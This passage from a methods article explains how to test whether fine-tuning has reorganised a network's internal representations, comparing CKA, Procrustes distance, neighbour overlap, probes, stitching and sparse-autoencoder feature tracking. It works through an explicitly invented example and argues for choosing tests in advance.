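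If both predictions succeed, each representation can be recovered from the other with a linear map, and training has at most rotated, shifted or rescaled it. If only the baseline can be predicted, the layer has kept its old features and gained others. If only the representation after training can be predicted, the layer has lost some of its old features. If both predictions fail, training has probably replaced some features, although it may have re-encoded them in a way that a linear map can't undo.

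The usual summary, the share of variance predicted, again gives more weight to large components. A researcher who cares about small features should report the result for each principal component separately.

### From information to use

The fourth premise requires evidence about particular information and about behaviour. A researcher can apply a linear probe trained on the baseline features to the new features without refitting it. If the probe still works, the information is available in the same format. If it fails but a refitted probe succeeds, the information has survived in a different format. If the refitted probe also fails, a linear readout can no longer recover that information from the layer.

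A researcher has to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses what has changed. Stitching tests whether the original network's later layers can work with the new activations. The researcher can also swap the changed part of the activations between inputs and see whether performance drops.

A third test is to freeze parts of the model during training. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task harmed performance on another more when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. They then froze the shared components and trained only the rest, which recovered part of the lost performance. This showed that changes to the shared components contributed to the harm, which the correlation alone could not have shown.

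Comparing the models' outputs also helps. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. Models with different representations can still behave the same way.

The table shows which of the five senses of reorganisation each check can detect.

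| Check | Rotated axes | Stronger or weaker features | New features beside the old | Changed neighbourhoods | Changed information or computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | No | If large | If large | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Procrustes distance | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | No | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Linear map, baseline to new | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Information gained |
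| Linear map, new to baseline | No | No | No | Sometimes | Information lost |
| Old probe | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Information lost or reformatted |
| Refitted probe | No | No | If it tests for them | Rarely | Information lost or gained, for the property tested |
| Stitching with a linear map | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Whether the old later layers can use the new activations |
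| Swapping activations between inputs | No | No | If the network uses them | No | Whether the network uses the changed part |

### An invented example with two endings

In a hypothetical example, a team fine-tunes a language model to predict from a restaurant review whether the reviewer will go back. One middle layer has a linear CKA of 0.62 with its pretrained version, and the team wants to claim that fine-tuning has reorganised the layer.

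The baseline layer has 50 uncorrelated components of equal variance. Fine-tuning may have multiplied the variance of one component, which represents the tone of the review, by 12 and left the other 49 unchanged. Or it may have kept 31 components and replaced the other 19, including the one for topic, with patterns unrelated to anything in the baseline. CKA is 0.62 in both cases, so the team can't tell from it which change occurred.

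The first checks give the same results in both endings, and the later ones give different results. Debiased CKA on 1,000 held-out reviews is still about 0.62. Repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds gives scores between 0.60 and 0.64, while equally long training on ordinary text gives 0.91 to 0.95. The fall is therefore real, repeatable and mostly due to the reviews or their labels. Fine-tuning on the same reviews with shuffled labels could separate those two causes. Dropping the inputs with the highest norms does not change the score.

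| Check | Tone strengthened | 19 components replaced |
|---|---|---|
| CKA without the new layer's largest component | 1.00 | about 0.62 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 1.41) | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| Variance of the new features predicted from the baseline | 100% | 62% |
| Variance of the baseline predicted from the new features | 100% | 62% |
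| Old probe for topic (90% on the baseline) | 90% | 50% |
| Refitted probe for topic | 90% | 50% |

The overlap figures assume that tone takes only two values, favourable and unfavourable, and that the other components follow bell curves. When fine-tuning strengthens tone, the distances between reviews with the same tone stay the same, so a review loses only neighbours with the opposite tone.

The Procrustes distance separates the two endings here, but it can also be large when no features have been replaced. It was 0.89 for the four reviews in the earlier example, where training only rescaled two features. The regressions are better evidence because they succeed completely in one ending and fall well short in the other.

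In the first possible outcome, the team divides the tone component by 3.5 to undo the stretch. This returns CKA to 1 and lowers accuracy at predicting return visits only from 84% to 83%. The team can report that fine-tuning made the tone component in this layer much larger, and that the increase contributes little to the task.

In the second ending, the team isolates the part of the new activations that the baseline can't predict and swaps it between reviews at random. Accuracy falls from 84% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Swapping an equally large part that the baseline can predict lowers accuracy only to 80%. The claim of reorganisation is now justified in the sense most readers would give it, because the relations among the inputs have changed widely, topic can no longer be decoded linearly from the layer, and the network relies on what replaced it.

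Real layers will often fall between these outcomes. For example, removing the largest component might raise the score to 0.8, leaving a smaller change to explain with the remaining checks.

### How well the measures track known differences

The reliability of these checks depends on the measures they use. Two sets of benchmarks have tested several of these measures against differences that researchers could establish independently. Ding and colleagues, whose deletion test showed how little CKA responds to small components, also collected sets of models or layers that differed in known ways. They took the most accurate member of each set as the reference, then calculated the rank correlation between the other members' distances from it and their shortfalls in accuracy.

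| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for the sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and number of components deleted | Probe for the sentiment of film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
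| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, image classifiers | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | not calculated |

All the rows except the last use versions of BERT. CKA does best where the layers differ in depth, which resembles the layer-matching test that first made it popular. The row for fine-tuning seeds is closer to the studies of fine-tuned models. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies do about equally well on ordinary test pairs, but their accuracy on pairs designed to mislead them ranges from 0% to nearly 60%.

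All three measures detected some of this difference from activations on ordinary sentences alone. CKA detected it least well, by a statistically significant margin in most layers. A correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation in rank unexplained. The row also compares fine-tuned models with one another, so it doesn't show how well CKA tracks a model's distance from its pretrained version.

All the measures did poorly when both seeds varied, and also on the corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets, or that variation from two sources at once is harder to account for. Two models can differ in how they handle unusual inputs in ways that all these measures barely detect.

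#### A broader benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures using 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether pairs of models that score as less similar also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether models trained under the same conditions score as more similar than models trained under different ones. The conditions involve random labels, planted shortcuts, or different amounts of augmentation (altered copies of the training data). The sixth test checks whether layers further apart in a network score as less similar.

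No measure did well everywhere. CKA came first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, was the best overall choice for images. The Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

CKA ranked first on text but has a weakness that matters for claims about replaced features. The shortcut test checks whether a measure can distinguish models trained on data with an added feature that gave away the answer from models for which that feature was less reliable or useless. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 out of 1, while each of the three measures based on neighbours scored 0.64. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, CKA scored 1.00. A team that suspects that a language model's features have been replaced would therefore benefit from including neighbour overlap.

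The results also depend on whether the representations are first scaled to the same size. Two versions of the Procrustes distance differ only in this step. In the random-label test with BERT, the version that scales them scored 0.49 and the version that doesn't scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations evidently distinguished these models, and CKA also discards this information.

The benchmark uses only each network's last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for the middle layers that fine-tuning studies often discuss. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns, so two models trained under the same conditions might represent their inputs differently for reasons the test doesn't capture.

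### Proposed replacements

Several recent papers try to improve on CKA. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) replace the Gram matrix with a table in which each input has nonzero entries only for its nearest neighbours. The entries shrink with distance, and every row has the same sum, so a distant outlier can't dominate. When they repeated a version of the experiment in which one of two clusters moves away from the other, their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), settled at a high value while CKA fell.

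On ReSi's tests, MKA had the best average rank for images, but CKA did clearly better on text. A simpler version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours did about as well as MKA, and in many cases better, so most of the benefit may come from ignoring large distances. That is a drawback when the researcher wants to measure changes in those distances. If fine-tuning pushes favourable reviews far from unfavourable ones, the MKA score may hardly reflect it.

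Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers before comparing two networks. They convert each layer's Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs, multiply the tables from different layers, and apply CKA to the products. Their method, AD-CKA, raised the rank correlation on the sets where the older measures did poorly, from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers, though the correlations remain modest.

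On ReSi, AD-CKA tracked differences in accuracy between BERT models with a correlation of 0.43, compared with −0.06 for CKA. It did worse than CKA at tracking differences in BERT's predictions (0.40 against 0.48), and its results on graphs were mixed. Layers spread across the network worked best for accuracy and the deepest layers worked best for predictions, so a researcher without a benchmark to consult wouldn't know which to choose. AD-CKA also merges layers, so it can't show which of them changed.

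#### Comparing features instead of activations

Another approach is to extract features first and compare those. Networks may encode more features than they have neurons by mixing them, which is called superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks with identical features can have a low CKA because they mix them differently. If each network mixes the same n features into m neurons at random, CKA is about m / (m + n). For 1,000 features in 250 neurons, that is 0.20. Pairs of networks that share only some of their features can score higher than pairs with identical features if they have more neurons.

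Linear regression between the activations has the same problem, so two failed regressions don't prove that features have been replaced. The layer may have kept the same features and packed them differently. A change in packing is less likely after fine-tuning than between separately trained networks, because a fine-tuned model starts with the baseline's packing.

Liu and colleagues recovered the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In simulations where they knew the true features, this restored most of the lost similarity. They also tested two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, features extracted from one model predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they had trained the autoencoders jointly so that one model's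 features could reconstruct the other's activations, which may account for part of the improvement.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to follow individual features through training. For each feature found at one checkpoint and layer, they calculate two scores at every other checkpoint and layer. For the first, they apply the original autoencoder to the new activations and correlate the feature's values with its original values over the same images. For the second, they train a new autoencoder on the new activations and find the feature whose values correlate best with the original's.

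Järve and colleagues take the higher of the two scores because the original autoencoder may miss a feature that has merely rotated, and a new autoencoder may fail to learn a feature that is present. They found that features moved between layers mostly early in training, more often towards earlier layers than deeper ones, and that the deeper layers settled sooner.

This kind of tracking comes closest to testing whether training has replaced old features with new ones, and it can identify the features involved. However, autoencoders are unstable and can split one feature into several or learn different features from one run to the next. Searching many features for the best match also raises the score expected by chance, as searching many pairs of layers does, so this method too needs a comparison with shuffled inputs.

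### Choosing the tests in advance

A researcher can keep trying different measures until one supports the desired conclusion. Applying five measures to each layer of a 40-layer model gives 200 scores, some of which will probably look striking, and varying the inputs or the treatment of tokens gives even more.

Choosing the direction of a relationship after seeing the results can change which measure looks best. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* compared CKA with other signals, including one based on changes in the model's attention. When the direction of the relationship was ignored, the attention signal ranked above CKA and had the strongest average correlation with the ability that remained, at 0.860. But a rise in the attention signal accompanied better retention in some groups of runs and worse retention in others. When the direction was fixed in advance, CKA was the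 better predictor, with an average correlation of 0.787 compared with 0.385 for the attention signal.

It is better to decide beforehand which sense of reorganisation is at issue than to rely on a single measure. A single measure can't distinguish the two endings of the invented example, and the researcher could still choose the layer, the inputs and the baseline. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore exactly those transformations under which the researcher would count two representations as equivalent. Someone who regards rescaled features as unchanged should therefore rely on the linear maps, and someone studying a search system should rely on neighbour overlap. The researcher can still report the other measures, but should not base the conclusion on them.

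Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose similar requirements for explaining why a model's behaviour has changed. The researcher first defines the behaviour and how large a change must be to count. In one of their examples, a medical assistant recommends urgent help in 90% of emergencies before a change and 20% afterwards, and the threshold is ten percentage points. The explanation must then hold when prompts are reworded, differ from what a placebo control produces, and predict the result of an intervention.

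The team with the restaurant reviews could write a one-page plan that names the layer or the rule for choosing one, the held-out reviews, the number of control runs, the main measure for the chosen meaning of "change", and the result that would count against the claim. If the team can't name a layer beforehand, it can pick the one with the lowest score on half of the reviews and run the checks on the other half.

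If the team notices something the plan didn't cover, it can report the finding as exploratory and test it on new reviews and newly trained models.
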